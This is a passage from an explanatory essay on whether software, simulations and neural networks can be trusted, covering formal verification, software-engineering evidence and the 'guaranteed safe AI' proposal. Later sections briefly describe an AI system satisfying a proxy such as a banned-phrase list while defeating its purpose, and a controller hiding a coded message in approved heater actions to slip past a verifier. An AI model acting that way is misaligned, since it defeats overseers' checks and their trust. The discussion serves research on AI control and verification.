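Hatton estimated that processing four weeks of recordings from a survey ship takes about 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations. Checking one per second would take three million years. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process epistemically opaque. *Can we trust Big Data?* (Symons and Alvarado, 2016) quotes the definition, under which a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if human limitations make knowing them all impossible. Humphreys thinks that many simulations are essentially opaque,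 and that a theory of knowledge centred on human abilities is therefore out of date.

Whether a simulation is opaque depends largely on which of its elements are relevant. Nobody can follow every pass that the division program might make through its loop, but nobody needs to, because the four-step proof covers them all. A large number of steps makes a simulation opaque only if there is no shorter way to establish what the steps do. For many simulations nobody has found one yet, but that may change.

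Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg made a more specific claim in 2010. They argued that when a climate model fails to match the data, scientists cannot trace the failure to one part of it, so the model has to stand or fall as a whole. Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, describes the three features on which they based this:

- Fuzzy modularity: the parts that represent the ocean, the atmosphere and so on affect each other continually, so it is hard to draw clean boundaries between them.
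- Kludging: programmers add inelegant patches that work for reasons nobody fully understands.
- Generative entrenchment: models inherit features from older models that are now hard to change.

Lenhard and Winsberg concluded that climate models are "analytically impenetrable" and likely to remain so. The coffee program shows how this can happen on a small scale. Once the scientist has adjusted the rate to make up for the extra minute, neither mistake is visible at 20 minutes. If a programmer then removes the fault, the prediction at 20 minutes rises to 47.0°C and becomes less accurate. A team in this position may prefer to leave the fault alone, especially if other parts of the model depend on the adjusted rate.

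### Newman's reply

Julian Newman, who writes about software engineering, thinks all this describes badly built software rather than a limit on human knowledge. Engineers divide a large program into parts with clear boundaries so they can understand and test each part separately. Early shortcuts lead to errors and extra maintenance later, a burden engineers call technical debt. Newman grants that blurred boundaries may make a climate model more realistic, but thinks they also make it harder to test and its results less reliable. He thinks nobody should take a simulation's results on trust, and that a patch reflecting a model's history is no reason to believe the model.

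His main evidence is a 2011 study by Li and colleagues of a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Faults that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as faults in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80 percent of these multi-component faults were in 20 percent of the components. On this evidence, developers can locate the parts of a large program that cause most of the trouble.

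The study supports Newman's conclusion only indirectly. It examined one commercial product, not a simulation, and did not compare well-designed systems with badly designed ones. The product's professional engineers also failed to remove these faults in 17 years. Newman also cites a study of climate models by Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook, but its results fit his conclusion poorly. The three climate models compared well with three open-source projects on defects per line of code. The teams may have recorded defects differently, and a program with few recorded defects can still be badly organised. But if climate software is fairly well made, poor engineering is probably not the only reason it is hard to analyse.

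Newman's reply works best for coding errors. A tester who can run the cooling calculation separately could use it to find the temperature after zero minutes. The answer should be the starting temperature, 90°C, but the adjusted program gives 86.7°C, so the test exposes the fault without a thermometer. Scientists have more elaborate versions of this test. In the method of manufactured solutions, for example, they choose an answer, work out an equation it solves, and check that the program finds it.

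But no such test can show whether the theory left out something important, such as evaporation. The real ocean and atmosphere affect each other continually, so even a perfectly organised climate model could match the data badly without revealing which part of its theory was wrong. Lenhard and Winsberg's claim is more plausible for errors of theory than for errors of code.

Symons and Alvarado also object to relying on separate parts because, even if testers check each part thoroughly, the connections between them create new paths that nobody has tested. Their example is climate modelling, whose accuracy they say has improved by only about a day per decade after 70 years of work. That figure comes from a review of weather forecasting, where it describes a success, since a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Weather models also have many interacting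 parts and far too many paths to test. But forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so they can measure how often and how badly their models go wrong.

Symons's co-author Ramón Alvarado later took a position close to Newman's on trust. Alvarado (2020) argues in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* that simulations are instruments. In his view, people may reasonably assume that a driver will stop at a red light, but scientists need positive evidence before they rely on an instrument.

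### Google Flu Trends

Symons and Alvarado's main example is Google Flu Trends, a service launched in 2008 that estimated the spread of influenza from Google searches. Google hoped it would be faster than official reports, which depend on patients visiting clinics. The service missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. After Google changed the algorithm, the service overestimated flu 100 times out of 108.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which Symons and Alvarado summarise:

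- The 2009 outbreak came outside the usual flu season, when people with the same symptoms searched for different words.
- The patients' ages and locations differed from those in the periods that Google had used to fit the model.
- Google neglected standard statistical methods, which could have corrected its estimates using the official reports.
- Google kept changing its search engine, and the results it showed people influenced what they searched for next.

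Symons and Alvarado see this disagreement as a sign of a deeper problem. They say the software had too many paths for anyone to test them all, which was bound to undermine efforts to reduce its errors.

But all four explanations concern the data, or the assumption that searches would keep the same relation to illness, rather than a fault in the code. The estimates would therefore have been wrong even if the program had done exactly what its programmers intended. This was a failure of validation, and testing every path through the code would not have prevented it. There may also have been coding faults, but Symons and Alvarado give no evidence of any.

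Google Flu Trends also counts against the general thesis that nobody can learn the errors of a large program without testing all its paths. Researchers found that its estimates were too high 100 times out of 108 by comparing them with official figures, without needing to see the code. The official figures served as a test oracle, although they arrived late. An error that nearly always goes in the same direction is also among the easier ones to correct.

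### Why scientists seldom use proofs

Formal proof could in principle separate errors in the code from errors in the theory by showing that a program solves its equations correctly, whether or not the equations are true. In *Formal Verification, Scientific Code, and the Epistemological Heterogeneity of Computational Science*, Imbert and Ardourel (2022) ask why scientists do not use formal methods more often.

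Some developers of scientific software do use formal methods. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses a model of coastal flooding that divides the ocean into 1,224,714 pieces, and engineers have formally checked that these pieces fit together properly and change from dry to wet as they should. At the University of Washington, a formal analysis of a machine for treating cancer with neutrons found several safety-critical flaws. Imbert and Ardourel also cite a 2018 survey of people who build simulations, in which 21.2 percent chose formal methods as their way of verifying them and 35.8 percent chose trial and error. The figure for formal methods is surprisingly high, and some respondents may have understood "formal" loosely. In defence and health care, it was over 40 percent.

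Imbert and Ardourel think that most scientists have good reasons not to prove their programs correct. A proof needs a specification, but researchers often write a program to explore a problem they do not yet understand, so they cannot specify in advance what it should do. Each formal method handles only certain properties and certain programming languages, and the tools are less developed for Python and Matlab, which many scientists use. Learning the tools takes time that researchers are under pressure to spend on publishing. Proofs are more attractive where a community uses the same program for years, has money for specialists, and would face serious consequences from a mistake. Imbert and Ardourel therefore expect verification to remain uneven across science unless the tools become much more versatile and easier to use.

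They wrote this before AI models could produce proofs for about a dollar each, which removes much of the time and training that proofs required. Those proofs were for short programs that already had specifications, though, and a simulation also needs a proof that its rounding and approximations stay within acceptable limits. A program whose purpose is still unclear also remains hard to specify, even with AI.

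That difficulty is smaller where the mathematics is already settled. Hatton's nine seismic packages used 14 algorithms with published definitions, so much of the specification existed before anyone compared the programs. A proof can also rule out faults like the one that shifted their data, which was reading a list one position too early or too late.

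## How good the evidence for software engineering practices is

Newman thought good engineering practice would make simulations easier to trust. For similar reasons, regulators expect makers of aircraft and industrial machinery to follow particular practices. Both approaches depend on knowing which practices work, and good evidence about that is scarce.

### Rules for the developer

DO-178C, the current standard for airliner software, has five levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. Developers at the higher levels have more checks to carry out and must test more thoroughly:

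| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every decision goes both ways |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | No set coverage |
| E | None | No requirements |

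Suppose the shop changes its rule so that an order earns the discount if it comes to at least £100 or the customer is a member. One test, a £150 order from a non-member, runs every line, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs an order that gets no discount, such as £50 from a non-member. Level A needs a third test, £50 from a member, to show that membership alone can change the result. The program would pass all three tests even if the programmer had typed "greater than" again. But DO-178C also calls for tests at boundary values, and an order for exactly £100 from a non-member would reveal the fault.

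IEC 61508 uses the same safety integrity levels to set target failure rates and to grade its lists of techniques. For example, it recommends formal methods of specification at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at level 4. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to explain why.

The usual objection is that following a practice is not evidence of a failure rate. A team that has used every technique for level 4 has shown that it worked carefully. To infer that its program will fail less than once in 100 million hours, you would need to know how often earlier programs built the same way have failed, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such figures. DO-178B, the previous version, also states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate.

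Jackson points out that the software industry has no records comparable to those for car accidents. The US government records about 40,000 fatal road accidents a year, and researchers have used such data to show that the stiffness and height of pickup trucks make them more dangerous to other drivers. Jackson adds that the coverage rule for level A is extremely costly and that studies had not yet confirmed its benefits.

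### Evidence about the product

Jackson would instead let developers choose their own methods but require direct evidence about the finished system. They would state its critical properties and write a dependability case, an argument that the system has those properties. To show that a radiotherapy machine never gives an overdose, the case would have to connect the program's calculations to the beam, the beam to the patient, and the operator's training to how the machine is used.

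An outside assessor should be able to check the argument with much less effort than it took to write. The developers must list every assumption they have not justified, so that it is clear who is responsible for each one. They must not claim too much, for instance by inferring from tests of only some inputs that a program is fully correct.

Studying an accident can reveal problems that a checklist of practices would miss. Jackson cites a radiotherapy machine in Panama that had US government certification but gave patients fatal overdoses in 2001 because its software was badly engineered. He also cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents attributed to software, in which coding errors were a cause in only 3 percent of cases. Problems with requirements and usability were far more common, so evidence about the code alone would miss most of what went wrong.

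Jackson thinks developers need a disciplined process. In 2003, officials certified one version of an electronic voting system, but the voting booths contained another. Without a process for tracking versions, even perfect evidence may be about the wrong program. Assessors can also mistakenly accept bad arguments, and researchers would have to measure how often this happens.

According to Jackson, companies that follow burdensome processes seem to produce more dependable software, but the processes may not be the reason. These companies tend to attract and reward careful people, who might have written good software anyway. Researchers need careful comparisons to separate the effect of a practice from the effect of the people who adopt it, and such comparisons have proved difficult.

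### Programming languages and bug fixes

Every programmer has to choose a language, and the best-known attempt to measure the effect of that choice is a 2014 study by Baishakhi Ray and colleagues. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) describes the study's method and reanalyses its data.

Ray's team studied 729 popular projects in 17 programming languages from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The projects contained about 1.5 million commits, or recorded changes to a program. The team counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a term such as "bug", "fix" or "error". They then estimated how the number of bug fixes varied with language, allowing for each project's age, size, number of commits and number of developers.

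Eleven languages differed significantly from the average. Where a typical project would have four bug fixes, the model predicted about five for C++ and about three for Haskell. Language explained less than 1 percent of the variation between projects, and Ray's team warned that even this small effect might have other causes. Yet Berger and colleagues found that 26 of the 30 citations that discussed the results treated them as showing cause and effect.

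Berger and colleagues also found serious problems in the data:

- The search for "fix" also matched "infix", a term for a way of writing operators, so some new features counted as bug fixes.
- The first commits in the language TypeScript dated from 2003, years before it existed. Files of translated text have the same ending, .ts, as TypeScript programs.
- The largest JavaScript project was V8, which is written mainly in C++. Most of its JavaScript commits were tests for errors in the C++ code, so C++ errors counted against JavaScript.

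They asked ten professional developers to check a sample of 400 commits, with three of them judging each commit. By majority vote, 36 percent of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes, and 11 percent of the other commits were bug fixes.

Another problem was the number of comparisons. If a researcher tests 16 languages that have no effect, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 56 percent. After Berger and colleagues corrected for this and fixed the errors they could, only four of the eleven associations remained. C++ had more bug fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer.

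Many people had read the original study as support for functional languages that check types (for example, whether a value is a number or text) before a program runs. The four languages whose results held up do not fit this pattern. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (Berger, Maj and colleagues, 2019) points out that Haskell checks types this way, Clojure does not, and Ruby is not a functional language.

Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the reanalysis had largely confirmed their work. With a less strict correction for multiple comparisons, seven of the nine associations in their revised 2017 paper were still significant. They also re-examined 12 of the commits that the developers had rejected and judged that ten were bug fixes. Their own earlier check had put the share of false labels at 16 percent, so the true figure may lie between that and the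 reanalysis's estimate.

Whether the surviving effects are "exceedingly small", as Berger and colleagues call them, depends on the comparison. Their final estimates imply that a C++ project has about a third more bug fixes than a Clojure project of the same age and size, a difference that would matter if the choice of language caused it. However, individual projects vary so much that the ranges predicted for the two languages largely overlap.

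A more basic problem is that the study counted bug fixes rather than bugs, so a team that looks hard for bugs and fixes them all will appear worse than a team that ignores them. Better statistics cannot correct for this. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021), another reanalysis of the same data, concludes that the effect of programming language varies considerably with other conditions, so the data give no simple general answer.

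*Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) uses 61,444 bugs that automatically generated inputs exposed in 559 projects, which is better data than guesses based on the wording of commits. The median was about 0.02 bugs per build, and it was low in every language. The spread was much wider for C++ and Rust than for Python. But the projects and their developers also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language.

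### Who does the research

Researchers have also tried to predict which parts of a program contain faults, so that testers know where to look. They train a classifier, a program that learns from past examples, on measurements such as the size of each part and how often it has changed. Hundreds of studies compare classifiers, but their results conflict.

*Researcher Bias* (Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, 2014) pooled 600 results from 42 of these studies and scored each on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing. The median score was about 0.3. The percentage of correct answers would be a misleading measure, because if only 5 percent of parts are faulty, a classifier that labels every part fault-free is right 95 percent of the time.

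They then asked what explained the differences between scores. The choice of classifier, which most of the studies were meant to compare, accounted for only 1.3 percent of the variation, while which research group did the study accounted for 31 percent. They concluded that it "matters more who does the work than what is done".

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* that research groups tend to reuse the same data. Of the 23 groups, 13 had used only one family of data sets. If one group always works with easy data and another with difficult data, their scores will differ even if the groups are equally skilled. Shepperd and colleagues used a method that attributes any variation shared between factors to whichever factor the analyst enters first, and they had entered the research group first.

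Tantithamthavorn and colleagues therefore looked only at results based on data from Eclipse, a programming tool. In those results, the choice of measurements mattered more than the research group. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, answered that the Eclipse data covered only 21 percent of the results and seven of the groups. When they repeated the analysis with data from NASA, which covered 58 percent of the results and 14 groups, the research group accounted for 21.2 percent of the variation and the classifier for 4.9 percent.

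The NASA result is good evidence that the research group matters, although the NASA family contains several data sets and the groups may have used different ones. The result is not evidence of dishonesty. Shepperd and colleagues accept that the group is probably a proxy for other factors, such as expertise. A team may use its favourite classifier well and the others badly, and a reader of that team's paper alone could easily mistake the team's skill for an advantage of the method.

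### Writing the tests first

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by giving people the same tasks and changing only the practice. In test-driven development, programmers write a small test before each piece of code, then write just enough code to pass it. Supporters say this produces programs with very few defects.

Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, list 36 earlier studies of the practice. The effects on quality that they could calculate ranged from 39 percent worse to 267 percent better. Most were case studies, many of which compared different systems built by different teams. In most of them the alternative was to write the whole program before testing any of it.

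Santos and colleagues ran 12 experiments at four companies and eight universities, with 411 participants. They compared test-driven development with a method in which programmers also work in small steps but write the tests after the code. Participants had two and a half hours for each task, such as writing a program to score a game of bowling. The researchers then ran about 50 hidden tests on each program and recorded the percentage it passed.

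Programs were slightly better when people wrote the tests after the code, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that some of the benefit in earlier studies came from working in short steps and testing often, regardless of whether the tests or the code came first. The task had a large effect on quality.

The experiments show that beginners should not expect test-driven development to improve their code right away. None of the participants had used it before, and the programs were short, so the experiments cannot show how it affects an experienced team over several years, where earlier studies reported the largest benefits.

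### Mathematics, engineering or science

People who study software also disagree about what kind of evidence to look for. Eden (2007), in *Three Paradigms of Computer Science*, traces this to three views of the subject. Those who see it as mathematics want to deduce with certainty that a program is correct. Those who see it as engineering rely on testing and disciplined development to show that a program is probably reliable. Those who see it as a natural science combine deduction with experiments.

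There are several ways to study whether programmers should use a language that manages memory automatically. A mathematician can prove that certain memory faults are impossible in such a language, without surveying any projects. An engineer can test the particular program a customer wants to use. A scientist can compare many programmers who use such a language with many who don't, to find out whether they make fewer faults overall or just different ones.

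Eden regards the three views as incompatible and prefers the scientific one. They may well be incompatible as accounts of what a program is, but the kinds of evidence their supporters favour can be combined. For example, one of Jackson's dependability cases could include a proof about the code, test results for the hardware and a study of how operators behave.

### Too few experiments

The evidence is weak mainly because researchers have seldom used strong methods. Ordinary scientific checks exposed the errors in the GitHub data, and the experiments on test-driven development separated two explanations that case studies had mixed together. But *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) describes techniques for separating cause from correlation as "not yet firmly established" in software engineering. The paper is a plan for a study of whether testing more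 of the code leads to fewer bugs, which matters to anyone paying for the coverage DO-178C requires.

Cost has been a large part of the problem. Berger and colleagues thought it too expensive to have several experienced teams write the same application in different languages. They also estimated that labelling every GitHub commit by hand, at two minutes each, would take 23 person-months, but 1.4 million commits would actually take about 23 person-years. AI models could now do much of this work, with people checking a sample. Sumner's translation of Bun suggests that AI agents could also write the same large program in several languages at an affordable cost, though the results of such an experiment might not apply to human programmers.

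More experiments would not help much with the rarest failures. The airliner record, including the 737 MAX, suggests about two losses due to software in 1.3 billion flying hours. Suppose half the fleet adopted a practice that halved this rate. Researchers would need to observe about 70 losses to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 90 million flying hours a year, that would take more than 600 years. They could study more common events, such as faults found in testing, but they would have to assume that a practice that reduces those events also reduces disasters.

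## Whether learned systems can be specified and proved safe

Coverage rules, programming languages and test-first development all concern code that people write. In a neural network, the code matters much less because it mostly multiplies and adds. What the network does depends on the numbers used in those calculations, called weights. Instead of people choosing each weight, a training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does well on a large set of examples.

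Many earlier AI systems reasoned from explicit models that people had written and engineers could read. Menzies and Pecheur (2004) thought these models were often simple enough for a model checker to search. Testing alone could miss faults. Their paper, *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, describes Remote Agent, which controlled a NASA space probe 60 million miles from Earth. It was tested for a year but still froze in flight, after a rare sequence of events that the tests had never produced.

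### Patterns instead of paths

Suppose the shop trains a tiny network to decide, from two measurements x and y, whether to send an order at once or have somebody check it first. The shop sends the order if the score is positive:

```
def score(x, y):
    a = max(0, x + y)
    b = max(0, x - y)
    return a - b
```

The second and third lines are ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. (The weights are all 1 or −1 here to keep the arithmetic easy.) The code has no "if", so one could say that it has a single path. Symons and Horner would presumably count each `max` as a branch, which makes four. The four combinations of units that are on or off are the network's activation patterns, and each one reduces the network to a simple formula:

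| Units that are on | Score |
|---|---|
| a and b | 2y |
| a only | x + y |
| b only | y − x |
| neither | 0 |

A third unit would double the number of combinations to eight, but at most seven could occur. A straight line separates the inputs that turn each unit on from those that leave it off, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. By the same reasoning, 100 units that read x and y directly have 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, of which at most 5,051 can occur. In networks with more inputs and layers, far more combinations can occur.

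Neither number measures how good the network's decisions are. If training had produced a last line of `a - 2*b`, the activation patterns would be the same, but the shop would hold back an order with x = 2 and y = 0.5 that it now sends. The fault would also be hard to locate. The billing program has one wrong symbol, but a network's decision can depend on all its weights together, so there may be no single weight to correct. Symons and Alvarado blamed untested paths for the errors of Google Flu Trends, which was also fitted to data, but counting paths explains even less about a neural network.

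### Proving that small changes do not matter

The property that researchers most often prove about a network is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the decision. If the input is x<sub>0</sub> and the largest allowed change to each number in it is ε, the claim is:

for every x within ε of x<sub>0</sub>, the network gives x the same label as x<sub>0</sub>

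For a photograph, an ε of 1/255 usually lets every pixel become one step brighter or darker. Nobody could test all the resulting pictures.

Interval bounds are the simplest way to cover them all. Take an order with x = 2 and y = 1, which scores 2, and let each measurement change by up to 0.4. Then x lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and y between 0.6 and 1.4. It follows that:

- x + y lies between 2.2 and 3.8, and so does a.
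- x − y lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and so does b.
- The score is at least 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4.

The score is always positive, so the network is robust at this point for changes of up to 0.4. The bound is conservative because it combines the lowest a, which requires a low x, with the highest b, which requires a high x. Better methods track how the units depend on the same inputs. One represents the possible inputs as a zonotope, a set described by a centre and a list of independent adjustments. Here x is 2 + 0.4s and y is 1 + 0.4t, where s and t can be anything from −1 to 1. The s cancels out of a − b, which leaves 2 + 0.8t, so the score is at least 1.2. According to *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026), a tool called AI² used zonotopes in 2018 to prove properties of image-processing networks.

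With changes of up to 0.6, interval bounds put the score between −0.4 and 4.2, which doesn't show whether the network is robust. The difficulty is that unit b may now be on or off, but a tool can consider the two cases separately. Unit a is on throughout, so only b needs to be split. If b is on, the score is 2y, which is at least 0.8. If b is off, the score is x + y, which is at least 1.8. The network is therefore robust to changes of this size.

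A robustness proof shows only that the network gives the same label to a picture and all its neighbours, even if that label is wrong. It also covers only one original picture at a time, although *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts zonotopes to claims about all inputs.

### Why the exact answer can be expensive

Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying a ReLU network, because the network has finitely many activation patterns and a computer can check the formula for each one in turn. The difficulty is that there can be too many patterns to check. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-hard. Tools for large networks therefore usually rely on methods that are never wrong but sometimes give no answer.

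Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that shows why verifying neural networks can be hard. Each starts as a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. The organisers turn the puzzle into a network that can produce a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that always verified networks quickly would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does. Like other worst-case results, this doesn't rule out success on particular problems, and four tools solved all 100 problems in this set, which had up to 100 variables.

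### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the competition. The best ones combined bounds that keep track of shared inputs with the splitting of cases. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four of the test sets:

| Networks | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
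| 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, 300 units each | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| An image classifier with 138 million weights | 20 minutes on average, at most | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Six image classifiers trained to be robust | 6 minutes on average, at most | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Two small vision transformers | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show that the number of patterns may matter little. Three hundred units have about 10<sup>90</sup> patterns, yet the winner settled many of the questions in about two seconds. When researchers first tried these questions, some attempts took days and others never finished. The properties also go beyond local robustness. One is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The 47 refutations are useful too, because each includes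 a situation in which a network breaks its rule.

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The classifier with 138 million weights was easier to verify than much smaller ones, although the tools were given only 18 questions about it, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 robustness claims, and the winning tool refuted 36. Training a network to be robust can also make it less accurate. On one set of pictures, the classifiers in the third row that were trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps labelled about 84 percent correctly, while those trained for eight steps labelled only about 57 percent correctly.

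The tools are programs too, so they belong to the trusted base. One early prototype gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 questions. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI model write the code. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers. This is weak evidence of its strength, because the winner's developers, who proposed these questions, had removed most of the pictures for which counterexamples exist. A tool that wrongly accepted everything would have done just as well, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Rounding is another difficulty, since many tools reason about exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs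 that a separate program can check.

### From pictures to text

Vision transformers are built like language models, but the two in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60 percent of pictures correctly. Results for language models are even more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds for the first two of the twelve layers in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The bounds cover attention, the step in which the model calculates how much each earlier word matters. For the first layer, computing them takes about a second per sample. They hold only near the chosen samples and do not establish what the model will write.

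Text also has no natural equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. Adding the word "not" is a small change that ought to alter the answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that capping how fast a model's output can change would prevent the sharp switches that some tasks need. A claim could instead cover every text up to a given length, but a checker that can only run the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible texts that are ten vocabulary items long. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets of texts with a structure that a tool can exploit, such as all questions of one form.

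One of the competition's test sets tries to get round this by using a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers. Some of the sentences ask a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers paraphrased each sentence, drew the smallest box containing all the paraphrases, and asked whether a small network gave every point in the box the same label. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, 662 of them with a counterexample. But a counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model.

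### "Harmless" as a specification

People often train a system on data because they cannot write down the rule it should follow. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Local robustness avoids this problem because it only compares the network's outputs with one another, and ACAS Xu avoids it because engineers can describe dangerous positions of two aircraft in numbers. Nobody has a comparable description of helpful and harmless behavior for a chatbot.

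*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Aspirin may help one person and endanger another who has a bleeding disorder, and the chatbot may not know which of them is asking. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

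A simpler stand-in, such as a list of forbidden phrases, is easy to check, but a system that is good at meeting its targets may satisfy the stand-in and defeat its purpose, for example by giving the same advice in other words. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proposes a strict definition of a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. This definition is precise enough to use in proving theorems, but it would allow accurate instructions for making a poison.

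### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues do not conclude that guarantees are out of reach. They propose a family of approaches, "guaranteed safe AI", with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what nobody is sure of.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

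"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. The lowest grade for a world model is having none, and the highest is a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want". Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

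Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a chemical tank that must never go above 50°C. The world model assumes that the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on and does not rise when it is off. Before each minute, the verifier lets the system turn the heater on only if the tank is at 48°C or below. The tank is then at most 50°C when the minute ends, and the verifier can keep the heater off after that. If the tank starts at 50°C or below, it never goes above 50°C. That the tank is at 50°C or below is a loop invariant, like the one for the division program, and it holds even if the AI system is a network that nobody understands.

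### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For the tank, if ε is one in a million per minute, that lower bound falls to 59 percent over a year. By the failure-free rule, supporting that ε with 99 percent confidence would take 4.6 million minutes, or nearly nine years, of observation in which the model is never wrong. Moving the problem to the world model can still be worthwhile, because engineers can use one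 well-tested model of a tank to check any number of AI systems.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs can cover only simplified versions of the world and would need detailed data about the world's starting state. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be correct without being exact if it gives bounds instead of exact predictions. For example, if the tank's thermometer can be off by one degree, the verifier only has to lower its threshold from 48 to 47. Engineers can also add a monitor that switches to a simple backup controller when the world stops matching the model.

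This reply is convincing for tanks, but less so for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways in which people might behave and requiring the verifier to check them all. If the list includes people who would misuse almost any advice, a chatbot's verifier would have to reject almost everything, but if it leaves them out, the guarantee does not cover them. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. They may be right, but that model might exist only inside the AI system, where nobody could check it.

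They reply that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can require a self-driving car to avoid collisions without defining what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ. That may well help people discover what they want, but it does not settle what counts as harm when people disagree.

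Some critics think that advocates of the verifier promise too much. Dickson says that advocates mostly hope to prove failure rates of zero. The 2024 definition is less strict, since it allows a bound on the probability of failure, and the tank example shows that a guarantee for one minute at a time can be enough. Another worry is that a clever system could hide dangerous effects in actions that the verifier approves, because a specification excludes only the effects that somebody thought to put in it. For example, the tank's controller could send a coded message by turning the heater on and off without ever breaking the temperature rule.

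### A change of plan

Dalrymple went on to run the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. It aimed partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. That forecast has held up well for ordinary programs, since AI models now write many of the proofs.

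The programme's aims have also changed. In its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now spends more on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and has widened their intended uses from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and scientific models, beginning with cybersecurity. The plan's long list of possible applications includes cryptography, medical devices and power grids, but no general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure, for uses including the containment of AI agents.

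### Proofs about the software around a model

Containing an agent does not require anyone to specify what is inside it. Suppose the shop lets a language model answer complaints and propose refunds in whole pence. An ordinary program decides what to pay:

```
def refund(paid, proposed):
    return max(0, min(proposed, paid))
```

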